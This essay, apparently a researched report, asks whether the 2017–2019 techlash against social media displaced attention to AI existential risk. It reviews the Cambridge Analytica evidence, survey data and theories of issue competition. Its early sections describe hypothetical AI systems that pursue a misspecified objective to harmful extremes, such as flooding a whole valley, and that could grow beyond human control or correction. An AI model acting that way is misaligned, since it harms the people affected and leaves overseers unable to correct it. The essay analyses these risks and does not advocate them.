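# Did the 2017–2019 backlash against social media displace concern about AI existential risk?

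## What were the two alarms, and what would it mean for one to displace the other?

The first alarm came in 2014 and 2015, when well-known scientists and entrepreneurs warned that artificial intelligence (AI) might one day wipe out humanity or permanently end human control over the future, which researchers call AI existential risk. The second began in late 2016, when the press, the public and politicians turned against large technology companies, especially social media firms, over misinformation and the harvesting of personal data. This backlash, which journalists called the "techlash", was strongest from 2017 to 2019.

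The order of events fits three explanations. The most obvious is that anger at Facebook drew attention away from the AI warnings. But the worry about machines may instead have survived with Facebook as its new example, or the warnings may have faded for reasons unrelated to that anger.

### The warnings of 2014 and 2015

Academics had worried about AI for years before newspapers took much notice. In *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, a survey of the British press, Nerlich (2023) recalls that when Cambridge academics and a co-founder of Skype set up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in 2012, some tabloids called it the centre for Terminator studies.

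On 1 May 2014 the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell took the subject to a general audience in a comment piece for The Independent, *Stephen Hawking* (2014). The occasion was a Hollywood film about AI, *Transcendence*. They wrote that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction could be "our worst mistake in history". They drew partly on Irving Good's 1965 argument that a machine cleverer than people could improve its own design, and that the improved machine could then do the same. They also wrote that the effects of AI depend in the short term on who controls it and in the long term on whether anyone can control it at all, two questions that later arguments about social media often ran together.

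The same year, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, named for an AI that far exceeds humans in nearly all intellectual tasks. He compared people facing the prospect of one to small children playing with a bomb. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, tweeted that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". Hawking told the BBC that full AI "could spell the end of the human race". The website Edge.org was still repeating his remark in February 2016, at the top of *Book excerpt* (2016).

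### Why a machine could be dangerous without malice

The argument behind these warnings applies even to a machine that hates no one. Russell (2014) gave a compact version in *Of myths and moonshine*. Suppose a system is given an objective that depends on only *k* of the *n* variables it can adjust. Russell argued that, in maximising that objective, the system will often push the remaining variables to extreme values, and if people care about one of those, the outcome may be very bad. He compared this to the story of King Midas, where "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want".

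A made-up example shows why the extremes appear. A planning machine divides a 100-hectare valley, flooding *x* hectares for hydroelectric power and leaving *y* dry for homes and wildlife. Suppose people value the result at √*x* + √*y*, so each extra hectare of either use adds less than the one before. The best plan is then an even split, worth about 14.1. But the designers gave the machine an objective that includes only power, √*x*, so it floods the whole valley, which is worth 10. Flooding the last hectare adds about 0.05 to the value of the power and destroys 1 unit of the value of dry land, but the machine's objective counts only the gain.

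A less capable machine with the same faulty objective floods only 60 hectares, a result worth about 14.07, almost as good as the ideal. With the wrong goal, the more capable machine does more harm. Hawking also used a dam to make this point in an October 2015 Reddit Q&A. In answers reposted by the Future of Life Institute, he said that the real risk "isn't malice but competence", and that an engineer who floods an anthill to build a green energy project need not have anything against ants. A goal that leaves out part of what its designers or users want is called a misspecified objective.

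A researcher could accept the valley without expecting human extinction, which would take two further steps. The machine would have to become far more capable than the people who might correct it, and they would have to fail to notice or repair the objective in time. In 2015 many AI researchers doubted that machines were anywhere near that capable. Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell, told Popular Science, in *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015), that people who had spent decades in the field knew how badly problems can scale, and that throwing resources at a system does not make its abilities explode. But he also said that developers often give systems fairly high-level goals, and that it was reasonable research to make sure the systems did not reach them in some way nobody had anticipated.

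### Two open letters, often taken for one

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that Tegmark helped to found, released an open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). The letter is mild. Its signatories called for research to make AI systems robust and beneficial, so that they do what people want, and mentioned the possible end of disease and poverty. The letter does not contain the words "extinction" or "superintelligence", although an accompanying research document had a section on superintelligence. Bostrom, Hawking and Musk signed it, as did the three founders of DeepMind, which Google owned, and Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory. At this point the big platforms' researchers appeared in public to be among the people acting responsibly on AI.

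The press made the letter sound much darker than it was. *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (Galef, 2015) listed thirteen outlets that covered it, and Popular Science attacked two of them, CNET and the BBC, for turning it into a call to save humanity from machines. Selman told the magazine that one purpose of the letter had been to calm that kind of coverage. Viktoriya Krakovna, a co-founder of the institute, was alarmed at how reporters had fixated on superintelligence. Although reporters had misread the letter, they had not invented the fear. The magazine had to add an update to its own article after Musk pledged $10 million for research to keep AI beneficial and spoke of outcomes from which civilisation might not recover.

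The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) followed in late July. More than 1,700 AI and robotics researchers and 11,000 other people had signed it by the time it was announced in Tegmark (2015), *Open letter on AI weapons*. They called for a ban on offensive weapons that select and attack targets beyond meaningful human control. They feared an arms race that would make such weapons cheap and common, "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", and put them in the hands of terrorists and dictators. This danger comes from deliberate misuse by people who control the weapons.

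Journalists confused this with the extinction warnings almost at once. ZME Science (2015) introduced the weapons letter with Musk's and Hawking's remarks on advanced AI, and attributed Musk's phrase "our biggest existential threat" to Hawking. Even Nerlich, writing in 2023, dates the weapons letter to the start of 2015, when the research letter appeared. The blogger Scott Alexander had already mocked this kind of coverage in *If The Media Reported On Other Dangers Like It Does AI Risk* (2014), which imagines a report that nuclear war could destroy civilisation and also put thousands of people out of work, though he conceded that the real coverage had been better than he expected. The confusion makes it harder to count articles on each subject, since a search for "AI" and "threat" in 2015 returns stories about killer drones, research funding and human extinction together.

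### The techlash and its name

The word "techlash" predates both the scandals that made it famous and the wave of AI warnings. In November 2013, Adrian Wooldridge of *The Economist* wrote a column titled "The Coming Tech-lash". It forecast public anger at the technology sector's newly rich, according to *Expect a Public Backlash Against the Uber-Rich Tech Elite* (Tennant, 2014). The passage quoted in Salon's *New York Times: Hey, look, a tech backlash!* (2013) is about oligopoly, tax avoidance, public subsidies and how few people Google employed for its size. It does not mention misinformation, and it mentions Facebook only as a company with an enormous number of customers.

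Five years later, the word was written without a hyphen and its main subject had changed. *Word of the Year 2018* (2018), from Oxford Languages, shortlisted "techlash", defined it as a strong and widespread reaction against the growing power of large technology companies, particularly those in Silicon Valley, and gave data privacy the central role. In January 2019 the American Dialect Society voted "techlash" its digital word of the year, according to *2018 Word of the Year is tender-age shelter* (2019). The Society's main award went to "tender-age shelter", a euphemism for the detention of migrant children. These choices show what people who work with language noticed, but they are weak evidence of what the public cared about.

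Better evidence for the date comes from the media scholar Nirit Weiss-Blatt. In October 2016 she proposed a study that she expected would document how promotional technology journalism was, but the 2017 coverage was so full of scandals that she had to change the project. For *The Techlash and Tech Crisis Communication* (2021), she used 253,462 articles and blog posts to find the peaks in coverage of the big companies, interviewed 13 journalists and 5 public relations professionals, and identified 2017 as the pivotal year. Her Techdirt article *Donald Trump Caused The Techlash* (2021) reports that the interviewees all traced the turn in one way or another to Trump's election in November 2016 and the argument over social media's part in it. These 18 insiders were speaking with hindsight and may have made the cause seem simpler than it was, and Weiss-Blatt's own data also pointed to many separate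 scandals.

In 2020 a reviewer in Australian Book Review called bad technology "our newest apocalypse," referring to the devices and services people used every day.

### Displacement, reframing or coincidence

"Displacement" here means that attention to one issue falls *because* attention to another rises, not just in the same years.

Displacement is about attention, which is easy to confuse with concern. Salience is how prominent an issue is in the news or in people's minds, while concern is how worried people say they are when asked. Someone who has not thought about superintelligence since 2015 may still tell a pollster in 2018 that it frightens her. If AI disappeared from the front pages while answers like hers stayed the same, the techlash could have displaced the topic without making anyone less worried. Conversely, heavy coverage may leave readers bored or unpersuaded.

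The displacement account holds that front pages, hearings and readers' patience are limited, and that Facebook took attention AI would otherwise have received. To support it, its proponents need to show that AI warnings received less attention when platform scandals broke, and preferably that they regained some as the scandals subsided.

On the reframing account, the worry survived with a different example, culprit or victim. Selman's January 2015 remark about systems that reach their goals in unforeseen ways would apply to a news feed as easily as to a robot. But the new version may not keep all of the original worry. A critic who blames a greedy company is asking who controls the technology, while one who blames software for pursuing clicks regardless of the consequences is closer to asking whether anyone controls it. If the two complaints share only the word "algorithm", it is a stretch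 to call them the same worry.

The coincidence account holds that attention to AI risk faded for reasons other than the techlash. Repetition may have dulled interest. Popular Science remarked in January 2015 that alarming coverage has a "half-life". Partial success may also have played a part. The Independent article had complained that hardly anyone outside a few non-profit institutes did serious research on the problem. By the end of 2015 there was Musk's $10 million, and he and others had announced a $1 billion project called OpenAI, so the advocates had less need of newspapers, and after the CNET and BBC headlines some had good reason to avoid them. Finally, Trump could have crowded out AI directly, with or without the backlash against Facebook. Dates alone would not easily separate this explanation from displacement by the techlash, because Weiss-Blatt's interviewees say his election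 set off the techlash too.

| What to look at | If displacement is right | If reframing is right | If coincidence is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | AI-risk coverage dips as platform scandals break and recovers between them | Examples change once the scandals supply new ones; coverage need not dip | The decline starts before late 2016, or follows events that have nothing to do with platforms |
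| Article counts and shares | Fewer articles on AI risk, with the largest drop where scandal coverage was heaviest | Fewer articles on superintelligence, more on algorithms that pursue harmful goals | Counts follow AI news, such as books, films and technical advances |
| Stated concern | May hold steady; a fall in step with the scandals would mean that worry was displaced as well | Holds or rises, and attaches to companies and existing software | Moves independently of opinion about technology companies |
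| What advocates said | They complain that editors and politicians only want to discuss Facebook | They cite platforms as a case of the old problem, or as the real one | They repeat the old message, or go quiet for reasons of their own |

The early dates only modestly support the coincidence account. In March 2016, *Bill Gates on Reddit* (Hutt, 2016) still featured Gates's agreement with Musk and Hawking about AI in its headline. *The Guardian* interviewed Bostrom that June, and in July 2017, well into the techlash, *The Independent* reported Musk calling AI "a fundamental existential risk for civilisation"; Nerlich cites both. A handful of stories cannot establish a trend, but these fit poorly with the idea that the wave of concern had ended from boredom before the election.

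The number of articles about existential risk and their share of AI coverage can also move in opposite directions. If a newspaper prints 100 articles on AI one year, 10 of them about existential risk, and 300 the next year, 15 of them about existential risk, the count rises by half while the share falls from 10% to 5%. The falling share looks like displacement, but the cause may be a boom in stories about chatbots and self-driving cars that had nothing to do with Facebook. The rising count suggests no displacement, but without the Facebook scandals the paper might have printed 25 articles about existential risk instead of 15. Yearly totals can't settle whether the scandals had an effect, so we need to compare weeks or newspapers that had more scandal coverage with those that had less.

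## What turned public anger on social media companies?

After the Brexit referendum of June 2016 and Trump's victory that November, journalists blamed social media for spreading false stories. In 2017 they reported that Russian operatives had posed as Americans online. The Cambridge Analytica scandal followed in March 2018, and in July 2019 the US government announced a $5 billion penalty against Facebook. There is strong evidence that Facebook let outsiders take data on tens of millions of people without asking them, but much weaker evidence that anyone used the data, or the Russian accounts, to change the result of a vote.

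### False stories and Russian-run accounts

The argument over social media began with fake news. In November 2016 BuzzFeed reported that fake election stories had drawn more shares, reactions and comments on Facebook than real ones. Weiss-Blatt, writing in Techdirt, calls this analysis "the first domino to topple". The counts are evidence that the fake stories spread widely, but not that readers believed them or voted differently because of them.

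In 2017 attention moved to the Internet Research Agency, an organisation with close links to the Russian government, whose staff had run accounts posing as ordinary Americans. On 1 November Facebook, Google and Twitter testified about the operation in Congress, and Weiss-Blatt thinks that hearing from all three at once made it more alarming. The companies' totals were also alarming. Facebook estimated that 126 million users could have seen the Russian material over two years, and Twitter estimated that its users had viewed such posts 288 million times in about ten weeks around the election. But Facebook's total could include people who never saw the material, and many of Twitter's views could have come from the same person.

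*Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) linked the survey answers of 1,496 American Twitter users to the posts in their feeds between April and November 2016. 1% of these users accounted for 70% of the exposures to Russian accounts. Strong Republicans, who were already very likely to vote for Trump, had about nine times as many exposures as Democrats or independents. In the last month of the campaign, the average feed contained about 4 Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians, and the median feed contained no Russian posts.

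The researchers then compared each person's preference in April with their vote in November. People with more Russian posts in their feeds had not moved towards Trump. The model's best estimate was that the posts lowered his support among the respondents by 0.18 percentage points, with a 90% interval from a loss of 1.15 points to a gain of 0.78. That estimate is close to zero, but Trump won Michigan by only 0.23 points, so the interval still includes effects that would matter in a very close state. The study is also observational, and it covers only Twitter, not Facebook or the emails that Russian hackers allegedly stole and released.

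Eady and colleagues add that a foreign campaign can succeed through the reaction it provokes in the country it targets. This may be the paper's most important point for understanding the techlash, because posts that changed few or no votes still gave journalists and politicians a reason to treat Facebook and Twitter as a danger to democracy.

### How Cambridge Analytica got the data

Cambridge Analytica, an American consultancy in the British SCL group, sold voter profiling to political campaigns. The fullest account of what it did is *In the Matter of Cambridge Analytica, LLC* (2019), a complaint by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator. The company had filed for bankruptcy and never contested the complaint. But the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates the use of personal data, seized the firm's computers and reconstructed much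 the same sequence of events.

It started with academic research at the University of Cambridge, where psychologists had found that they could predict people's scores on five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) from the public pages they "liked" on Facebook. People who liked George W. Bush, hip-hop and the film *How to Lose a Guy in 10 Days*, for example, tended to have conservative and conventional personalities. Cambridge Analytica's chief executive, Alexander Nix, wanted to use this method on American voters.

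He found a partner in Aleksandr Kogan, another Cambridge psychologist, who already owned a Facebook app. At the time, Facebook let app developers collect data about users' friends as well as the users themselves. In April 2014 it announced that it would end this, but it gave existing apps another year, so Kogan's app could still collect friends' data when a new one could not. On 4 June 2014 Kogan's company, Global Science Research, signed a contract with SCL to collect profiles in 11 US states, score them for personality and match them to voter records. The work later covered all 50 states.

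Next, a survey company recruited Americans and paid them a few dollars each to answer questions and give the app access to their Facebook accounts. News reports usually call this a personality quiz, which makes it sound like something people did for fun. Half of the participants at first refused to give access. Kogan and Cambridge Analytica then added a promise that the app would not download "your name or any other identifiable information". But it did download each participant's Facebook User ID, a permanent number that links directly to the person's profile.

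Between 250,000 and 270,000 Americans used the app. It gave Kogan the names, birthdates, locations and likes of 50 to 65 million of their friends, roughly 200 for each participant. These friends had not taken a survey or agreed to have their data collected. Facebook later put the worldwide total at up to 87 million people.

Kogan had survey answers only from the participants, so he trained an algorithm on their answers and likes, and used it to assign personality scores to their friends from likes alone. Kogan and SCL then used names, birthdates and locations to match about 30 million of the profiles to registered US voters, whose voting histories and consumer data SCL already held. SCL's analysts used the combined records to predict traits such as partisanship and to sort voters into clusters that a campaign could target with advertisements.

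Journalists first reported on Cambridge Analytica's use of Facebook data in December 2015. In response, Facebook told Cambridge Analytica and Kogan to delete the data. In April 2017 Nix signed a certificate stating that SCL had deleted it, but the ICO later found that his staff were confused about how well the deletion had worked.

### Did it change votes?

In March 2018 *The Observer* and *The New York Times* published the account of Christopher Wylie, a former Cambridge Analytica employee, and the story spread worldwide. In its most dramatic version, the company had worked out the personalities of millions of voters and used this knowledge to put Trump in the White House, and perhaps to take Britain out of the European Union. For that to be true, the personality scores had to be reasonably accurate, a campaign had to use them, and advertisements matched to personality had to work better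 than ordinary ones by enough to swing an election.

The accuracy of these predictions is doubtful. Elizabeth Denham, then the UK Information Commissioner, closed her three-year investigation with a letter to Parliament, ICO (2020). Her staff had examined 31 servers and more than 300,000 documents, and found that SCL relied mainly on widely available tools, such as free libraries of standard algorithms. Its models had some success with the people whose data had trained them, but were probably much less accurate for anyone else. Kogan's personality scores were nearly all for people outside the training data, since only the paid participants had answered any questions. Kogan was generally prepared to trust a score based on 10 likes, whereas researchers had shown that an algorithm needed about 300 to judge someone's personality better than a spouse could.

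Denham also doubted the company's boast of 5,000 data points on each of 230 million American adults. SCL's own employees were sceptical, and some worried about the gap between what their bosses told the public and what the models could do.

It is harder to establish whether a campaign used the scores. Denham suspected that some of the data, or models built from it, had informed advertising in the 2016 presidential election, but her staff could not determine which data had gone into which campaign. She concluded that nobody could have used the data Kogan shared with SCL in the Brexit referendum, because it was about American voters. She also found no sign that Cambridge Analytica had done more on Brexit than some early work on the UK Independence Party's membership data.

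The Brexit claim probably stems in large part from the work of AggregateIQ, a Canadian firm that had built software for SCL and also placed Facebook advertisements for Vote Leave, the official Leave campaign. Some witnesses described AggregateIQ as SCL's Canadian branch, which it denied. Denham found that AggregateIQ had used Facebook's standard targeting tools for Vote Leave.

Her letter led to some exaggeration in the other direction. Byline Times, in *Outside the system* (2020), complained that supporters of Brexit were treating a letter of limited scope as proof that nobody had done anything wrong. The complaint was fair, because Denham had already fined Vote Leave £40,000 and Leave.EU, a rival campaign, £15,000 for breaking the law, and a separate agency's case against Nix ended with him banned from serving as a company director for seven years.

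Research on personality targeting gives the company's sales pitch a little support. In *Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion* (2017), Matz, Kosinski and colleagues aimed advertisements for consumer products at Facebook users according to their likely extraversion or openness. People were more likely to click on an advertisement that suited their personality. Kosinski told the Stanford Graduate School of Business that such targeting was "effective as a tool of digital mass persuasion". But changing one's vote, which may mean giving up a lifelong loyalty, is a bigger step than clicking on an advertisement for a product.

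*The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) tested real political advertisements from Facebook on more than 1,200 people in Britain. People rated an advertisement as slightly more persuasive when its style matched their own openness to experience. The researchers estimate that matching would move an extra 2,490 people in every 100,000 past the midpoint of the rating scale, and they note that smaller shifts can decide elections. However, someone who moves from finding an advertisement slightly unpersuasive to finding it slightly persuasive may still vote as before. The researchers consider Cambridge Analytica's original claims "most likely exaggerated".

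Other experiments suggest that detailed profiles add little. Tappin and colleagues (2023) found that messages chosen to suit their audience could be up to 70% more persuasive than the best single message for everyone, according to *On the Use of Proxies in Political Ad Targeting* (2024). But tailoring messages to one attribute worked as well as tailoring them to several, and David Rand, one of the researchers, told MIT News, "We didn't find much evidence that microtargeting works". These results cast doubt on the company's main selling point, which was that it knew thousands of things about each voter.

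Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, had the language model GPT-4 write a message for each reader, using up to nine facts about the reader's background and politics. These messages shifted opinion by 4.83 percentage points on average. Messages that GPT-4 wrote without any information about the reader shifted it by 6.20 points, and the difference could easily be due to chance. A later experiment, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found no advantage for tailored messages over a single generic one. GPT-4 had no personality scores to work from, so these results don't rule out the personality-based targeting that Nix was selling, though he was selling it in 2014, with human copywriters and much cruder models.

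The question remains open. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* builds on the finding by Simchon and colleagues that matching advertisements to personality makes them more persuasive. But a small advantage per advertisement is constrained by the limited effect of advertising in general. Aggarwal and colleagues (2023) concluded that even large digital campaigns in presidential elections probably have modest effects on which side's supporters turn out. Cambridge Analytica may have helped Trump slightly, but nobody has shown that it won him the election.

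Some researchers still repeat the stronger story. *Leveraging Mobile Sensing Technology for Societal Change Towards more Sustainable Behavior* (2023), a paper on a different subject, says the company influenced both Trump's election and the Brexit vote. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) says it advertised directly to every Facebook user in the United States. More than three years after Denham's letter, Simchon and colleagues wrote that the company was involved in the Vote Leave campaign, though they were cautious about its claims. Much of this goes back to Nix, who had a strong commercial reason to tell clients that he could sway voters by playing on their psychology, and many of his harshest critics believed him.

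The Cambridge Analytica scandal also gives little support to the idea that the techlash continued the earlier worry about AI. Machine learning played a part in the scandal, and claims that software knew people better than their families did made it sound a little like science fiction. But people at Cambridge Analytica chose the goal and took the data deliberately. In 2014, Hawking and Russell had distinguished the question of who controls AI from the question of whether it can be controlled at all. The scandal was about the first question and gave people little reason to ask the second.

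### Why Facebook had to pay $5 billion

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2019) accused Facebook of breaking a 2012 order that forbade it to mislead users about their privacy, a charge that did not depend on whether the data had changed any votes. Facebook had let apps take data about users' friends even when those friends had chosen the most restrictive sharing settings. The friends could stop this only through a separate page of app settings, which Facebook did not mention on its main privacy page. The FTC also accused Facebook of collecting phone numbers for a security feature and using them for advertising as well.

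The penalty was almost 20 times the largest any authority had previously imposed for a breach of privacy or data security. The ICO had fined Facebook £500,000. The commissioners approved the settlement by only 3 votes to 2. Rohit Chopra, who voted against it, objected that it gave Mark Zuckerberg and other executives immunity for their part in the violations. Digital Trends (2019) calculated that the penalty was about 9% of Facebook's revenue for the previous year.

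### How technology journalism turned

News reports about Kogan's data collection in December 2015 led to a request to delete some files, while reports in March 2018 set off a worldwide scandal. The later stories had a whistleblower and far more detail. But the biggest change between the two dates was that Trump had become president, which fits Weiss-Blatt's claim that his election triggered the techlash.

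Her evidence that the coverage changed is good. In an interview on *How Pack Journalism and Predictable Crisis PR Responses Have Influenced the Techlash*, a podcast from ITIF, a Washington think tank hostile to the techlash, she explained that in a typical earlier year coverage of the big companies peaked with product launches, share offerings and mergers. Reporters were already writing about privacy failures, lay-offs and investigations, but those stories got so much less coverage that she had to go looking for them. In 2017, coverage peaked with the scandals instead.

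The peaks can show when the coverage changed, but she relied on her interviews to explain why. One interviewee called Trump's election "the underlying theme," though it was not the most common subject. Another thought there would have been far fewer negative stories under President Hillary Clinton, because almost everyone in the technology business and the technology press was against Trump. On this view, Silicon Valley employees felt guilty about the result, and more of them began talking to reporters.

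Still, several of the big stories of 2017 had nothing to do with the election. In February Susan Fowler, a former Uber engineer, published her account of sexual harassment at the company. The WannaCry cyber-attack and the theft of personal data from the credit agency Equifax also made headlines. Weiss-Blatt counts all these among the causes of the techlash, alongside the election and the companies' growing size.

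Reporters' habits added to the anger. Weiss-Blatt describes a pack mentality in which journalists watch *The New York Times* and a few other prestigious outlets, then cover the same story from the same angle. The companies' apologies made things worse. She analysed 130 of their statements and found nearly the same message repeated: we meant well, bad people misused our product, we are sorry, and we have more work to do. Critics saw this as dodging responsibility. Techdirt's *TECHLASH 2.0* (2021) illustrates the change in tone with a 2017 headline about America falling out of love with Silicon Valley and a 2018 headline about a "tax-avoiding, job-killing, soul-sucking machine".

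Pack journalism could also displace other technology stories, because an editor whose rivals are all covering Facebook has less room for them. Weiss-Blatt's data cannot show whether this happened to AI, because she tracked coverage of companies, and a warning about superintelligence may not mention any.

### How far public opinion moved

Public opinion of the industry worsened over the same years. Pew Research Center's *Americans have become much less positive about tech companies' impact* (2019) reports that the share of Americans who thought technology companies had a positive effect on the country fell from 71% in 2015 to 50% in 2019, while the share who saw a negative effect rose from 17% to 33%. Gallup and Knight Foundation's *Techlash?* (2020) reports that positive views of the internet industry fell from 60% to 43% between 2015 and 2019, while negative views rose by 14 points to 30%.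 These figures don't show whether the fall came after Trump's election, after Cambridge Analytica, or gradually throughout.

Trump's election may explain why journalists changed their minds about the companies better than it explains why the public did. If anger about his victory had been the main reason, Democrats should have turned against the companies much more than Republicans did. Pew found that positive views fell by similar amounts in both parties, and by 2019 they were less common among Republicans (44%) than Democrats (54%). In a 2018 Pew survey, 72% of Americans thought it likely that social media sites were censoring political views the sites disliked.

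Gallup and Knight Foundation's survey supports the same conclusion. In it, 80% of Democrats but only 23% of Republicans were very concerned about foreign interference in elections. The parties nearly agreed on the privacy of personal data, with 65% of Democrats and 73% of Republicans very concerned. The evidence for the Cambridge Analytica story was also strongest on privacy. Misinformation was the greatest concern overall, at 74%. Only 30% were very concerned about workers losing their jobs to technology and AI, the lowest share for any of the eight issues listed, which did not include human extinction.

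Adam Thierer of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, doubted that any of this amounted to a revolt against technology. In *Amidst "Techlash," Many Americans Still View Technology Industry in a Positive Light*, he pointed out that churches, colleges and the media had lost favour too, and that technology companies still came second only to churches in Pew's list. He is right that the industry remained fairly popular, and the general decline may account for some of its losses. Positive views of churches, for example, fell from 59% to 52% in two years.

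But a general loss of trust in institutions cannot explain why Republicans' views of technology companies worsened, because their views of big business in general improved. Among Republicans, positive views of large corporations rose from 34% in 2016 to 45% in 2019, and positive views of banks edged up after 2017. The fall in positive views of churches came largely from Democrats.

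## Does worry about one technology crowd out worry about another?

Anger at Facebook could have displaced the AI warnings only if the two were competing for something scarce, such as space in newspapers, time in Congress or people's capacity to worry. Researchers have studied such competition since the 1970s, and they have better evidence for a limit on attention than for a limit on worry. In recent work on AI, researchers have mostly asked the reverse question, whether talk of extinction distracts people from harm AI is already doing.

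### Why public interest in a problem fades

People can lose interest in a problem before it is solved. Downs (1972), in *Up and down with ecology*, argued that most major domestic issues in the United States go through the same "issue-attention cycle". At first only experts and interest groups are alarmed. Then a dramatic series of events frightens the public, who are confident that the problem can be fixed quickly. Gradually people realise that a solution would be expensive and that many of them benefit from what causes the problem. Some get discouraged, some avoid thinking about it and some get bored, and the problem then receives much less attention, apart from occasional revivals.

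The AI warnings fit the start of this cycle well. Academics worried for years before Hawking and Musk alarmed the public in 2014, and Musk's $10 million was the kind of hopeful response Downs expected. The later stages fit less well, since by 2016 nobody had asked the public to give anything up to make AI safe. Downs also thought that the problems most likely to go through the cycle hurt a minority of people and come from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful few. Superintelligence had not hurt anyone, and would hurt the whole population if the warnings were right. Facebook's handling of personal data is a better match, because it funded a free service that hundreds of millions of people enjoyed.

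Supporters of displacement, reframing and coincidence could all quote Downs. He wrote that by the time people tire of one problem, another is usually alarming them, and that the new problem attracts more attention because it is novel. By that account, alarm about Facebook would have drawn away what attention remained on a topic that was already fading, which is partly displacement and partly coincidence. But he also wrote that aspects of an old problem may "become attached to some other problem" that later dominates public debate, which fits reframing.

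Downs relied on his own impressions, mainly of environmental politics. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested the idea on 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 when the US federal government created, replaced or abolished an organisation. Almost every policy area had a clear peak in activity. Two-thirds of the organisational changes in environmental policy, for example, came between 1970 and mid-1982. But in areas that peaked in the 1940s or 1960s, activity was on average 66% higher after the peak decade than before it.

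Downs had expected something like this, because he thought institutions set up during a scare usually outlast it. OpenAI and the Future of Life Institute could likewise keep working on AI risk whether or not newspapers covered it. Still, government reorganisations are an indirect measure of public attention, and boredom does not explain all the peaks. Defence had 61% of its changes in the 1940s, largely because of the Second World War. Some issues also never fade in the way Downs described. *Why do issues whose time has come stick around* gives American gun control as an example.

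### Competition for limited space

The sociologists Hilgartner and Bosk (1988) put more weight on rivalry between problems. They treated public attention as scarce and argued that each public arena, such as the news media, has a limited "carrying capacity". Problems and their promoters have to compete for a place, then keep it by supplying fresh drama. Success in one arena also helps in the others. The Cambridge Analytica story had all these advantages, with a whistleblower, new revelations and politicians who wanted answers. The warnings about superintelligence had famous supporters but few events, so reporters often had little new to report beyond another quotation from Hawking or Musk.

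Hilgartner and Bosk suggested ways to test their model but did not test it. Eighteen years later, Nisbet (2006) complained that researchers had often described waves of media attention but done little to specify or test what drives them.

Rogers, Dearing and Chang (1991), in *AIDS in the 1980s*, thought Downs's cycle and Hilgartner and Bosk's competition were compatible, because competition moves an issue from one stage of attention to the next. If they are right, a normal-looking rise and fall in AI coverage would not count against displacement. We would still need to know whether another issue caused the fall.

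Zhu, in *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction* (1992), turned competition into a mathematical theory. He argued that the public agenda is zero-sum, so one issue can gain attention only if others lose it. In its simplest form, if *s*₁, *s*₂, …, *s*ₙ are the shares of attention that *n* issues receive, then

*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₙ = 1,

and any increase in one share requires an equal total decrease in the rest. This guarantees that something lost attention when Facebook gained it, but not that AI did.

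How much coverage AI risk would lose depends on which stories compete for the same space. Suppose a newspaper increases its Facebook stories from 10 a week to 30 and cuts everything else in proportion to make room. If it prints 1,000 stories a week and the editor can cut any of them, the other 990 fall to 970, and 5 weekly stories about AI risk become 4.9, a drop too small to notice. But if the Facebook stories have to fit into a technology section of 60, the other 50 fall to 30, and the 5 stories about AI risk become 3, a 40% drop.

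Zhu tested his model on three issues that were then in the news and found that some competed with each other for attention, while in other cases one issue took attention from another but not the reverse. Peng and Zhu (2022), in *Competition, Cooperation, and Coexistence*, studied the American public agenda from 1958 to 2020 and described it as "an unsettled question" whether issues mainly compete or mainly help one another.

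### Is worry limited too?

The psychologist Elke Weber, who studies how people judge the risk of climate change, has argued that people have a "finite pool of worry", so when they worry more about one threat, they worry less about others.

Related worries may instead strengthen each other. Someone who learns that Facebook let strangers take her data may become more suspicious of everything technology companies build, including AI. Reporters hired to cover Facebook's algorithms can also write about other algorithms. In both cases the techlash would have increased concern about AI, or at least made it easier to revive. This seems most likely when people see the two dangers as parts of one subject rather than as separate problems that both involve computers.

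### The claim that extinction is a distraction

Since 2022, the main argument about crowding out has been over whether worry about existential risk takes attention away from AI's present harms. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and in May 2023 leading AI scientists and company heads signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. *Nature*'s editors soon published an editorial telling people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, quotes their claim that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". Alex Hanna and Emily Bender argued in *Scientific American* that people should concentrate on the real harm AI was causing.

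Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023), explained how the distraction might work. Governments pass a limited number of laws each year, and academics and funders cannot deal with every problem at once. People also copy one another's interests, so public debate tends to narrow. The policies suited to different risks may also conflict. Limits on releasing AI models openly might help prevent an uncontrollable system, but could also make it harder to keep the industry transparent and competitive. Richards and colleagues did not want to stop research on existential risk. They compared the risk with that of asteroid strikes, which could also wipe out humanity. Governments spend relatively little on asteroid strikes because other problems are more pressing.

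This is a reasonable account of how distraction could happen, but they gave no evidence that it was happening. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) looked for that evidence and broke the argument into steps. Talk of existential risk supposedly increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws about systems that do not exist yet. These effects then supposedly distract people from present harms.

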